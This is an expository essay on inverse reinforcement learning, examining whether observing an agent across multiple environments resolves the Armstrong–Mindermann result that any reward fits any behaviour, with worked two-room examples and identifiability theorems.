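# Multi-environment identifiability as a reply to the no-free-lunch result for inverse reinforcement learning

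## Why behaviour alone does not separate planner from reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, which is a numerical score for states or actions, and a machine learns behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, is to infer the reward from the behaviour. Engineers have applied it to driving, where even a willing expert struggles to describe good driving. A psychologist might use it to learn what a mouse in a maze wants. It also interests people who want AI systems to act on human goals, because a machine that knew a person's reward could get more of it than the person does, instead of copying the person's mistakes as an imitator would.

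That last hope depends on distinguishing goals from mistakes. The usual methods treat the agent as optimal, or as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability and errs only at random. But people err systematically. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline.

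In the student's case, the *environment* consists of the states the student can be in (the number of days left and pages written), the actions open to them (write, sleep, see friends) and the chances of moving from one state to another. It contains no reward. The *policy* is the rule that gives the student's action in each state. The *reward* is a function that scores states, or actions in states, and represents what the student wants. The *planner* is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it includes every bias the student has. A *decomposition* of the observed policy is a planner and a reward that together produce it.

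Several combinations of planner and reward could explain the student's month. The student may have wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later than they did and overestimated it. They may also have put too much weight on the short term and enjoyed long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues point out that, in this last case, a machine trying to help might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

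### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this holds beyond the example. They assume the learner knows the environment and the person's complete policy, so further observation would teach it nothing. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described a similar problem, in which the learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of everything a human would do. He called this the "easy" problem, but still thought it was wide open.

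Let p be a planner, R a reward and π the person's policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π. By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, take the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The student's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to finish on time, to miss deadlines, or to own as many staplers as possible. By the same theorem, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward.

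The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. They connect it with David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without some further premise. The likelihood of a policy given a reward is a sum over planners, each weighted by its prior probability. Behaviour does not provide these weights, and without them the likelihood is undefined.

Not knowing the reward would matter less if a machine could play safe. To show that it can't, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on *regret*. The regret of a policy π under a reward R, starting from state s, is what the best possible policy would earn minus what π earns:

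Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*_R(s) − V^π_R(s).

The bound comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied a machine that sees its reward through a channel that may distort it. If any distortion is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true one, and a learner that knows nothing about the planner is in the same position. Whatever policy π the machine then follows,

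max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)(s).

The proof by Everitt and colleagues pairs each reward R, which lies between 0 and 1, with its mirror image, 1 − R. Over t steps, a policy's totals under the two add up to t. The distortion can hide which of the two is the true reward, so the machine follows the same policy under both. For the reward with the widest gap between the best and worst achievable totals, the policy's regret under that reward and its regret under the mirror image add up to this gap, so at least one of them must be at least half of it. Since the gap is also the largest regret any policy could have, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

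The factor of one half is tight. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a two-state example in which the reward is for being in one of the states and the machine doesn't know which. The machine can do no better than alternate, and it loses half the attainable value whichever state is rewarded. However, the bound describes the worst case over all conceivable rewards and doesn't give the probability that an inferred reward will be that bad. The no-free-lunch theorem also predates Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. In the published NeurIPS 2018 reviews of that paper, one reviewer objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem, and considered the results on simplicity to be the important novelty.

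### The degenerate and negated decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three very simple false decompositions, so a learner cannot dismiss Theorem 1 by assuming that all false decompositions are complicated. All three are *degenerate*, meaning that either the planner or the reward accounts for all of the behaviour.

- The indifferent planner with zero reward, (p_π, 0). The planner p_π returns π for every reward, so it returns π for the reward that is zero everywhere. On this account the student wants nothing and merely has habits.
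- The greedy planner with a reward for doing what the policy does, (p_g, R_π). The planner p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. R_π is 1 for the action that π prescribes in a state and 0 for every other action, so p_g(R_π) = π. Here the student wanted each thing they did, the missed deadline included.
- The anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward, (−p_g, −R_π). This planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The student dislikes every action they take and always picks the one they dislike most.

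A machine that accepted the first explanation would have no reason to prefer any outcome to any other. One that accepted the second would find no mistakes to correct, since the student's regret under R_π is zero in every state. If it maximised R_π, it would miss the deadline just as the student did. This is why Christiano calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair". Without one, even a perfectly accurate account of behaviour only lets a machine imitate the person.

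The fourth false decomposition does more harm, because it keeps all the structure of the true one. For any planner p, let −p be the planner given by (−p)(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is the true pair, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the *negated decomposition* (−p, −R) fits the behaviour equally well. It describes a student who wants to miss the deadline but plans for the opposite of what they want. A machine that accepted this decomposition would work competently against the student.

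Opposite rewards can also explain the same behaviour without such a perverse planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the odds that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence to suggest that his hand is stronger. In this one hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and under both Alice is acting sensibly on her beliefs about the cards.

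### Why short descriptions do not help

No-free-lunch results are common in machine learning, and the usual way round them is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair yields the person's policy and takes only one more short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Conversely, a few instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For example, a program can wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input and add a zero reward, or wrap it in a reward that gives 1 for following the policy and add a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs therefore lie within a constant c of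 the shortest description that any compatible pair can have (Proposition 7). The true pair (p, R) and the negated pair (−p, −R) also differ in length by at most c, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other (Proposition 8).

The size of c depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that gives the true pair a one-character name. The propositions apply to "reasonable" languages, meaning those that express the wrapping and the minus signs briefly.

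A machine is supposed to act on the reward it infers, so the sign of that reward matters a great deal. In physics, a tie of this kind would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same result, draws the comparison with a rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions. Nobody has to settle which theory is right, because either will do for predicting.

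Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture, without proof, that a *reasonable* decomposition, one that matches human judgements about what is rational, is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9). Their evidence is qualitative. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner has to specify how large this effect is and that it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Subjects facing the Allais paradox, a standard puzzle about choices between gambles, disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a reasonable decomposition seems to contain information that the policy lacks. If the conjecture is true, Occam's razor favours a degenerate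 decomposition over the reasonable one. Even if it is false, the razor may fail to choose between them, and the problem of the sign remains because Proposition 8 doesn't depend on the conjecture.

They argue that other measures of simplicity do no better. If running time and length both count, the indifferent planner is still simple, because it runs as fast as the policy does. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them. But when Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, reappeared on the AI Alignment Forum, Rohin Shah added a note that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggestive about other techniques.

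### Three kinds of unidentifiability, and the reply

A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it, up to changes that don't affect decisions. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two ways in which identification fails for an agent that plans optimally. *Representational* unidentifiability arises because adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes no decision. *Experimental* unidentifiability arises because two substantively different rewards may produce the same behaviour in one environment. A mouse that always takes the shortest path to corner x may care only about x, or may also like a spot y on the way. Moving the walls can reveal which is true, and Amin and Singh prove that experimental unidentifiability disappears if the environments can be chosen freely enough.

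Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of unidentifiability, which arises because the agent may be irrational and the learner does not know how it plans. In *When Your AI Deceives You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) cite this as the reason a system can't learn both how a human chooses and what the human values without further assumptions.

They also deny in advance that the remedy for experimental unidentifiability works here. They say in the abstract that the problem "cannot be resolved by observing the agent's policy in enough environments", but make the weaker claim in the body that it "cannot necessarily be resolved by observing the agent in many tasks". In a footnote about Alice, they grant that in practice one could tell whether she wanted love or money by watching her in other circumstances, for instance when she knew what Bob held. They answer that anyone who reads Alice this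 way already relies on *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about reward or rationality that observation cannot supply.

The planner in Theorem 1 takes a reward and returns a policy for one fixed environment, and the paper contains no separate theorem for several. Shah and colleagues observe that the pathological solutions arise partly because the planner may do anything in a different environment. They propose that a person plans in the same way across sufficiently similar environments, and that the planner should be simple, although they do not think this is enough on its own. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an economics survey of how to infer preferences from choices, suggests that identification may be possible when researchers can watch subjects in different environments. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling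 Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, hold that a useful account of a model's preferences should explain its behaviour across distinct strategic settings. The models they fitted in one social dilemma kept some predictive value in others, but Abels and colleagues had chosen the possible kinds of planning error beforehand.

In the strongest version of the reply, a person acts in environments M₁, …, Mₙ with policies π₁, …, πₙ. The planner now takes an environment as well as a reward, and a single planner p and a single reward R must satisfy p(Mᵢ, R) = πᵢ for every i. This is stricter than the setup used by Shah and colleagues, who hold only the planner fixed and let the reward vary from task to task. An indifferent planner that returns one policy everywhere fails as soon as the student works differently in a term with two deadlines. A greedy planner with a fixed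 reward fails when the student, in the same state as before, acts differently because the same action now leads somewhere else. Adding a new entry for each environment would rescue either planner, but its description would then grow with the number of environments. The explanation that the student wants to finish on time and underestimates the work stays the same length, and it also predicts the student's behaviour in environments not yet observed. Given enough varied environments, the true planner and the true reward should be the only short explanation left.

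## How several environments reveal the reward when the planner is known

The multi-environment reply works best on an easier problem, in which the learner already knows how the agent plans and only has to infer the reward. Observing the agent in several environments can then resolve ambiguity about the reward that remains after observing it in one, and there are theorems on how many environments are needed and how they must differ.

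### An optimal agent

Amin and Singh assume that the agent plans optimally, that its reward depends only on its state, and that the experimenter can put the agent in any environment built on a fixed set of d states. They find the reward with a two-stage search.

The first stage finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs of states. For the pair s and s′, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the other state. If the agent stays in s, the reward of s is at least that of s′. A single environment can include d/2 such pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates, and about log₂ d environments are enough to leave only the best state. The same procedure finds the worst.

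The second stage uses gambles to measure the reward of every other state. The agent can never leave the best and worst states. In any other state s, it can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Suppose it gambles when α is 0.3 and stays when α is 0.4. Then the reward of s lies between 60% and 70% of the way from the worst state's reward to the best's. Each further environment halves this interval for all the states at once. The whole search needs O(log(d/ε)) environments to measure every state's reward to within ε, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. For a thousand states and an error of 0.01, that is fewer than 30 environments.

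No experiment can rule out the false explanation that all states have the same reward, because every policy would then be optimal, including the one the experimenter observes. Amin and Singh handle this by definition, requiring their method to recover the reward only when it is not constant.

Real experimenters can't rearrange the world so freely, so in a simulated test Amin and Singh let the learner only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured the learner's largest error on any square. The lowest error from a single maze was above 5. One learner chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as it could, and its error after 25 mazes was 0.27. The better of two learners that drew their mazes at random still had an error of 0.97, which the first learner had reached after 16 mazes.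 An error of nearly 1 is large enough to confuse a square that has a reward of 1 with an empty one, so the choice of mazes mattered as well as their number. The simulated agent was optimal, as the learner assumed, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with an agent that makes mistakes.

### A Boltzmann-rational agent

An optimal agent's choices show which action is best, but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices also show the size of the advantage, because the larger it is, the more often the agent picks the better action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what an observer can learn from such an agent. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads them over the actions. A larger λ makes its choices more random. The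 discount factor γ, which is below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

Let f(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) the probability that this leads to s′. Let v(s) be the value of s, meaning the discounted total, entropy included, that the agent expects from s onwards. The agent then chooses a with probability

π(a|s) = exp( [f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) − v(s)] / λ ),

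where the sum runs over the next states s′. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the formula in Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

The theorem allows any choice of v, and each choice gives exactly one reward for which v is the true value function and π is the agent's policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves one free number per state, so the observer can't separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to.

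A small example shows the ambiguity and how to resolve it. An agent can be in either of two rooms, each with the same two buttons. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and let the reward per step be 1 in room 2 and 0 in room 1. With the doors open, button k leads to room k. Both rooms offer the same choices, so their values differ only by the immediate reward of 1 in room 2. Pressing button 2 is therefore worth γ × 1 = 0.5 more than pressing button 1, and the agent presses it with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5) = 0.622.

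An agent that was indifferent between the rooms but received a reward of 0.5 for each press of button 2 would also press it with probability 0.622. A whole family of rewards fits this behavior. If the reward for room 2 is δ higher than for room 1, then by Theorem 1 the bonus for pressing button 2 is (1 − δ)/2. The true reward has δ = 1 and no bonus. At δ = −1 the agent prefers room 1, but the bonus is large enough that it keeps pressing button 2 and ending up in room 2.

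When the doors are locked, the agent stays put whichever button it presses, and it presses each button half the time. If it got a bonus of 0.5 for pressing button 2, it would still press that button with probability 0.622, so its behavior rules out that explanation. The bonus must be zero, and the agent's behavior with the doors open then gives δ = 1. Its behavior with the doors locked would not be enough to determine δ, because an agent that can't change rooms doesn't reveal which room it prefers.

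### Potential shaping and the second environment

The trade between room and button is a case of *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of states. Along any path, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted at the next step, which leaves only the potential of the starting state. That is the same for every path the agent could take, so the agent's choices don't change.

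In the example, let Φ be 1 for room 2 and 0 for room 1. Shaping takes away the 1 for being in room 2 and adds 0.5 for moving there. When the doors are open, pressing button 2 is the same as moving to room 2, so shaping turns a reward for being in the room into a reward for pressing the button. When the doors are locked, pressing the button and moving to the room are no longer the same, so a reward defined on rooms and buttons can't be reshaped in the same way in both environments.

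Cao and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Two environments, with transition probabilities T and T̃ and discount factors γ and γ̃, are *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′), for every s and a,

can hold only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side is a change to the reward that would leave behaviour in one of the environments as it was. The condition therefore requires that only the addition of a constant goes unnoticed in both. By their Theorem 2, at most one reward then fits both policies, up to a constant. It is also possible that no reward fits, in which case the agent didn't have the same reward in both environments or didn't plan as the learner assumed.

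Two environments are typically enough, whereas the search by Amin and Singh needs more as the number of states grows. Cao and colleagues tried the method on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Every fit to a single policy, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but got the reward wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the fits recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. This amounts to watching two agents who want the same things but differ in patience. The reply concerns one person with one planner, so it has to rely on changes to the environment.

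Sometimes one environment is enough. If the observer knows that the agent cares only about rooms, the bonus for button 2 must be zero, and the observer needs only the environment with open doors. A known deadline can also replace the environment with locked doors. At the last press there is no later room to reach, so an agent that cares only about rooms presses each button half the time. Cao and colleagues prove general versions of both results, with conditions on how the states are connected.

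### What the learner must know beforehand

The theorems take λ, γ and the form of the planner as given, and the inferred reward depends on these assumptions. In the two-room example, an agent that cares only about rooms presses button 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γδ/λ)) when the doors are open, and half the time when they are locked. Together, the two observations establish only that γδ/λ is 0.5. An agent twice as random, for whom room 2 is worth 2, would behave the same way, and so would a less patient agent with γ = 0.25 and room 2 again worth 2. A learner that wrongly believed γ to be 0.9 would infer that room 2 is worth 0.56, and the observations would not contradict it.

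More environments can supply some of the missing numbers. If the buttons took effect one step late, the agent would press button 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γ²δ/λ)), and comparing this with the undelayed case would give γ. No environment separates λ from the size of the reward, since doubling both leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. But λ affects only the scale of the reward, so the learner can tell which room the agent prefers without it. Calculating γ, however, works only if the learner already has the right formula for how the agent chooses.

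### Which environments are enough

The value-distinguishing condition is awkward to check directly because it refers to all possible functions w and w̃. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent rank test. The test uses a matrix with one row of blocks for each action a. Each row contains I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, where I is the identity matrix and T¹_a and T²_a contain the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. With |S| states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the full matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

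The rank is the number of independent equations that the two policies give for the 2|S| unknown values. It must be 2|S| − 1, one less than the number of unknowns, because the reward can be recovered only up to a constant. Two rooms have four unknown values, so the rank must be 3, which is what the open and locked doors give together. Watching the open doors twice gives a rank of only 2, however long the observer watches.

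Environments that differ at random pass the rank test easily. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 problems with 18 states and five actions, and every one reached the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed, although they differed only in whether the agent slipped in a random direction 20% or 40% of the time. In practice the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a margin by which the estimated matrix must pass.

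No number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Suppose the agent likes sunshine. A sunny day raises the value of all its actions equally, so its choices never reveal this preference. Economic models often contain variables of this kind. Rolland and colleagues tested one in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. With 400 states, identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but the rank was 552.

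This matters less than it seems, because a learner can choose well without knowing about a preference that never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward recovered from two environments gives optimal behaviour in a third if and only if watching an agent in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this in a grid where wind pushed the agent around. The reward remained unidentifiable, but once the learner had watched four agents, each in a different wind pattern, watching a fifth in another pattern added no information. The recovered reward also produced the right policy in winds the learner had not seen.

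### What other kinds of data leave open

People give evidence about a reward through their behaviour and also by reporting which of two courses of action they prefer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what each kind of data would leave undetermined about the reward if a learner had unlimited data of that kind from one environment. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action.

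| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Potential shaping, and redistribution among next states |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Rewards for moves that are impossible in this environment |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of behaviour | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach |

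*Redistribution* means raising the reward for one possible next state and lowering it for another so that the action's average reward stays the same. It also covers any change to the reward for a move that never happens. The comparisons have Boltzmann noise, and they reveal more than perfect comparisons would because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the two options are in value. That advantage depends on the mistakes having exactly the form the learner assumes.

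Redistribution does no harm while the environment stays the same, but it can leave the learner with no information about some rewards when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can fit all the behaviour in one environment and still have any average value in another, for every state and action whose consequences differ between the two. For example, pressing button 1 in room 2 always takes the agent out of the room when the doors are open. Data collected with the doors open therefore can't reveal the reward for pressing button 1 there and staying, which is what happens once someone locks the doors.

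This result requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution disappears, but some potential shaping remains and can still lead to wrong actions when the environment changes. Suppose a machine watches the agent with the doors open and concludes that the agent likes button 2. Someone then rewires the buttons so that button 1 leads to room 2. If the machine presses button 2 on the agent's behalf, the agent stays in room 1 and earns no reward.

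More data from the same environment does not remove the ambiguity either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that for Boltzmann-rational agents the squared error in the reward's parameters shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But its measure weights each error by how strongly behaviour reveals it, so errors that behaviour does not reveal are not counted. Combining different kinds of data may also help little, because Skalse and colleagues observe that most kinds share much the same ambiguity within a single environment. They recommend using data from several environments instead.

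Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, ask how a teacher should choose those environments. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to a goal or contact with lava. An environment reveals the weights only through differences in features between the available courses of action. If a second environment allows a new kind of difference, some incorrect set of weights will fit any amount of feedback from the first environment but fail in the second.

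Larian and colleagues' algorithm first picks environments that together expose all the available constraints on the weights, and then picks demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops within them. They tested it on 50 layouts of a small grid and 50 of a lava maze, holding out ten of each. On the held-out layouts, the learned reward led to zero regret in the grid and close to zero in the maze. A teacher that spread the same number of queries at random did worse, even though it used more layouts (5.2 on average against 4.3, for demonstrations in the grid). The choice of environments mattered, as it did in Amin and Singh's walled mazes. The teacher in these tests knew the true reward and gave feedback without mistakes, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

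## Which false decompositions several environments rule out

When the demonstrator is a person, the learner must infer both the planner p and the reward R from the policies p(M, R) it observes in different environments M.

Shah and colleagues also expect several environments to help here. They argue that a person's behaviour should change with the environment, but the algorithm that produces it should stay the same if the environments are similar enough.

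This assumption alone excludes very little, because any rule that assigns a policy to each combination of environment and reward counts as one planner, however erratic. Shah and colleagues point out that such a planner can still turn any reward into any policy, so they also require the planner to be simple. They also admit that assuming a single planner is strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. The student who underestimates how long a paper takes may estimate cooking times quite accurately.

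The two-room example shows how far assuming a shared, simple planner helps rule out each false decomposition. The calculations below are derived from the definitions, and neither Shah and colleagues nor Armstrong and Mindermann carry them out. The same agent presses button 2 with probability 0.622 when the doors are open and 0.5 when they are locked, but the learner no longer knows that the agent is Boltzmann-rational or the values of its γ and λ.

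### Greedy and anti-greedy planners

Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner always picks the button with the higher immediate reward. To match an agent that randomises, it needs noise, so here it chooses each button with probability proportional to the exponential of that button's reward. This resembles an assumption in many existing methods, which Cao and colleagues note tacitly treat the agent as myopic.

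The greedy planner produces a probability of 0.622 with the doors open only if button 2 is worth 0.5 more than button 1, and a probability of 0.5 with the doors locked only if the buttons are worth the same. No single reward for rooms and buttons meets both conditions, so the greedy decomposition fails. The anti-greedy decomposition also fails, because its planner needs button 2 to be worth 0.5 less than button 1 with the doors open and the same with the doors locked.

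Economists apply this kind of test to real choices. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, formalise an argument from research on Medicare Part D, the American insurance scheme for prescription drugs. Patients paid 25% of further costs until their total spending for the year reached $2,510, then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A myopic patient cuts back only after crossing the first threshold, but a forward-looking patient who nears it late in the year cuts back before crossing it. If a prescription is worth the same to the patient at two levels of spending below the threshold, an early cutback rules out a planner that ignores the future.

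Ruling out the greedy planner still leaves many others. The two environments can't separate γ from the difference in value between the rooms, so even an agent that barely looks ahead (γ = 0.01) but values room 2 at 50 fits both. Leaving aside values close to 1, Abbring and Daljord can usually reduce the possible discount factors to a finite list, but only if they also assume the reward of one reference action is known. Even then, in one of their worked examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices.

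### Planners that ignore the reward

An indifferent planner with one fixed policy also fails, because it presses button 2 equally often whether or not the doors are locked. But a planner can ignore the reward without ignoring the environment. Let p be the true planner and R\* the true reward, and define a planner q by

q(M, R) = p(M, R\*) for every environment M and every reward R.

The agent's real goals are built into q. Whatever reward q receives, it computes what the agent would do in M and returns that policy. Pairing q with a reward of zero therefore fits the behaviour with both open and locked doors, even though a zero reward would mean that the agent wants nothing.

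It also predicts behaviour in environments the learner hasn't seen. Suppose button 1 now leads to room 2 and button 2 to room 1. The true agent then presses button 2 with probability 0.378, and q predicts the same probability. Its description is also short, consisting of the true planner, the true reward and an instruction to discard the input. It needs no new entry when the number of environments grows. The multi-environment reply relied on simplicity and prediction to rule out every short explanation except the true pair, but these criteria can't distinguish the true pair from this one.

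The planner takes a reward and an environment as inputs, but only the environment varies across the observations. However many environments the learner watches, it sees only how the planner acts on the person's own reward, so the observations don't determine how the planner would respond to a different one.

In the looser setup of Shah and colleagues, the reward may change from task to task. If a person behaves differently in the same maze on two occasions because they want different things, q can't explain both behaviours. But the learner can then no longer assume a single fixed reward, which is what makes two environments enough when the planner is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends a more direct remedy, which is to collect behaviour on tasks where researchers know the reward or can label it. This adds information about the reward that the original observations lacked.

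### The negated decomposition

No number of environments rules out the negated decomposition. Once the planner takes an environment as an input, the definition of its negative becomes (−p)(M, R) = p(M, −R). For the negative of the true reward, this gives

(−p)(M, −R\*) = p(M, R\*) for every M.

The two minus signs cancel whatever M is, so a new environment can't tell the pairs apart.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, reversing the planner means reversing the sign of λ. In the formula from Cao and colleagues, the logarithm of π(a|s) is f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) − v(s), all divided by λ. The values v satisfy

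v(s) = λ log Σ exp( [f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)] / λ ),

with the outer sum over actions a. Change f to −f and λ to −λ. The equation for v then holds with −v in place of v, because each bracket changes sign along with the λ beneath it. In the formula for the policy, everything above the line and below it changes sign, so the probability stays the same. This works for any transition probabilities T and any discount factor γ.

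In the two rooms, let λ be −1 and let room 2 be worth 1 less per step than room 1. With the doors open, γ times the difference in value between the rooms, divided by λ, is 0.5 × (−1)/(−1) = 0.5, which again gives a probability of 0.622. With the doors locked the probability is 0.5, and with the buttons rewired it is 0.378. An agent with a negative λ chooses worse actions with exponentially higher probability, so here it tends to head for the room it dislikes.

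Cao and colleagues exclude such agents by requiring λ to be at least zero. Their theorem that two suitable environments determine the reward up to a constant depends on this requirement. Doubling both the reward and λ fits the data equally well and changes only the reward's scale. Multiplying both by the same negative number also fits equally well, but it reverses the inferred preferences. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, requiring λ > 0 removes the negated pair. A model of an optimal agent has no λ to restrict, so if the agent in Amin and Singh's search were minimising its reward, the learner would mistake the worst state for the best.

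Shah and colleagues concede that even if an optimal person plans in the same way everywhere, a learner could infer that the person is minimising the negative of their true reward. They therefore add an assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks. In their experiment, a learner that did not start by assuming the person was close to optimal best predicted behaviour in new mazes, but planning with the rewards it inferred yielded almost no true reward.

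Because the planner and reward are the same in every environment, the learner has only one choice of sign to make for all of them. If it knew from some other source that the agent preferred room 2 to room 1, it would know the sign of λ in every environment.

Reversing the sign is also one case of a more general problem, which is that a learner can make any reversible change to the reward as long as the planner undoes it before planning. Suppose the student wants staplers, but has a planner that treats staplers as finished papers and finished papers as staplers. This student works exactly like one who wants finished papers, whether the term has one deadline or two. This description is only slightly longer than the true one, and requiring λ > 0 doesn't exclude it because its λ is already positive. To exclude it, the learner has to assume that the planner pursues the reward it receives.

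### When the state records the environment

The argument against the greedy planner assumed that an agent in room 1 is in the same state whether the doors are open or locked. But a person in a locked room usually knows that the door is locked, and a full description of their state would include this. If the states are "room 1, doors open", "room 1, doors locked" and so on, the reward can include a bonus of 0.5 for pressing button 2 only when the doors are open, and the greedy planner then fits both environments. The anti-greedy planner fits with the opposite reward. An indifferent planner with one fixed policy also fits, because that policy can now prescribe different behaviour when the doors are locked.

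With such labels, the separate environments become parts of one large environment, and Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 applies to it. Their framework allows labeled states, since they mention in a footnote that the state can contain the agent's whole history. This may be why they claim that watching the agent in enough environments doesn't solve the problem, although they don't state this reasoning.

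A labelled reward can be written briefly even though it covers every environment, which answers the possible objection that it needs a new entry for each one and so becomes too long. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a trivial reward that fits any behaviour, the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes each action. With labelled states, a short program can compute this reward for every environment from the true planner and the true reward. For pressing button 2, the reward is −0.47 with the doors open, −0.69 with the doors locked and −0.97 with the buttons rewired. The greedy planner turns these numbers back into probabilities of 0.622, 0.5 and 0.378. This pair puts the whole agent into the reward, as q does with the planner.

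Labels also undermine the theorems that assume a known planner. The trivial reward makes the value of every state zero, so an agent gains nothing by looking ahead, and the reward fits an agent that looks ahead as well as it fits a greedy one. To recover a reward from two environments, Cao and colleagues assume that the agent has the same reward for the same state and action in both.

Economists call such an assumption an *exclusion restriction*. In the Medicare example, the patient's spending so far is part of the state, and the restriction is that the value of a prescription doesn't depend on it. Abbring and Daljord show that without any such restriction, the same choices fit every discount factor from zero up to, but not including, one. The problem extends to planners with a bias towards the present. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring,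 Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that for any degree of present bias and any discount factor, some reward reproduces the choices exactly. Two exclusion restrictions usually leave a finite number of combinations of present bias and discount factor. But the paper finds that, with real samples, only the product of the present-bias and discount factors can be estimated precisely, and the separate estimates are poor.

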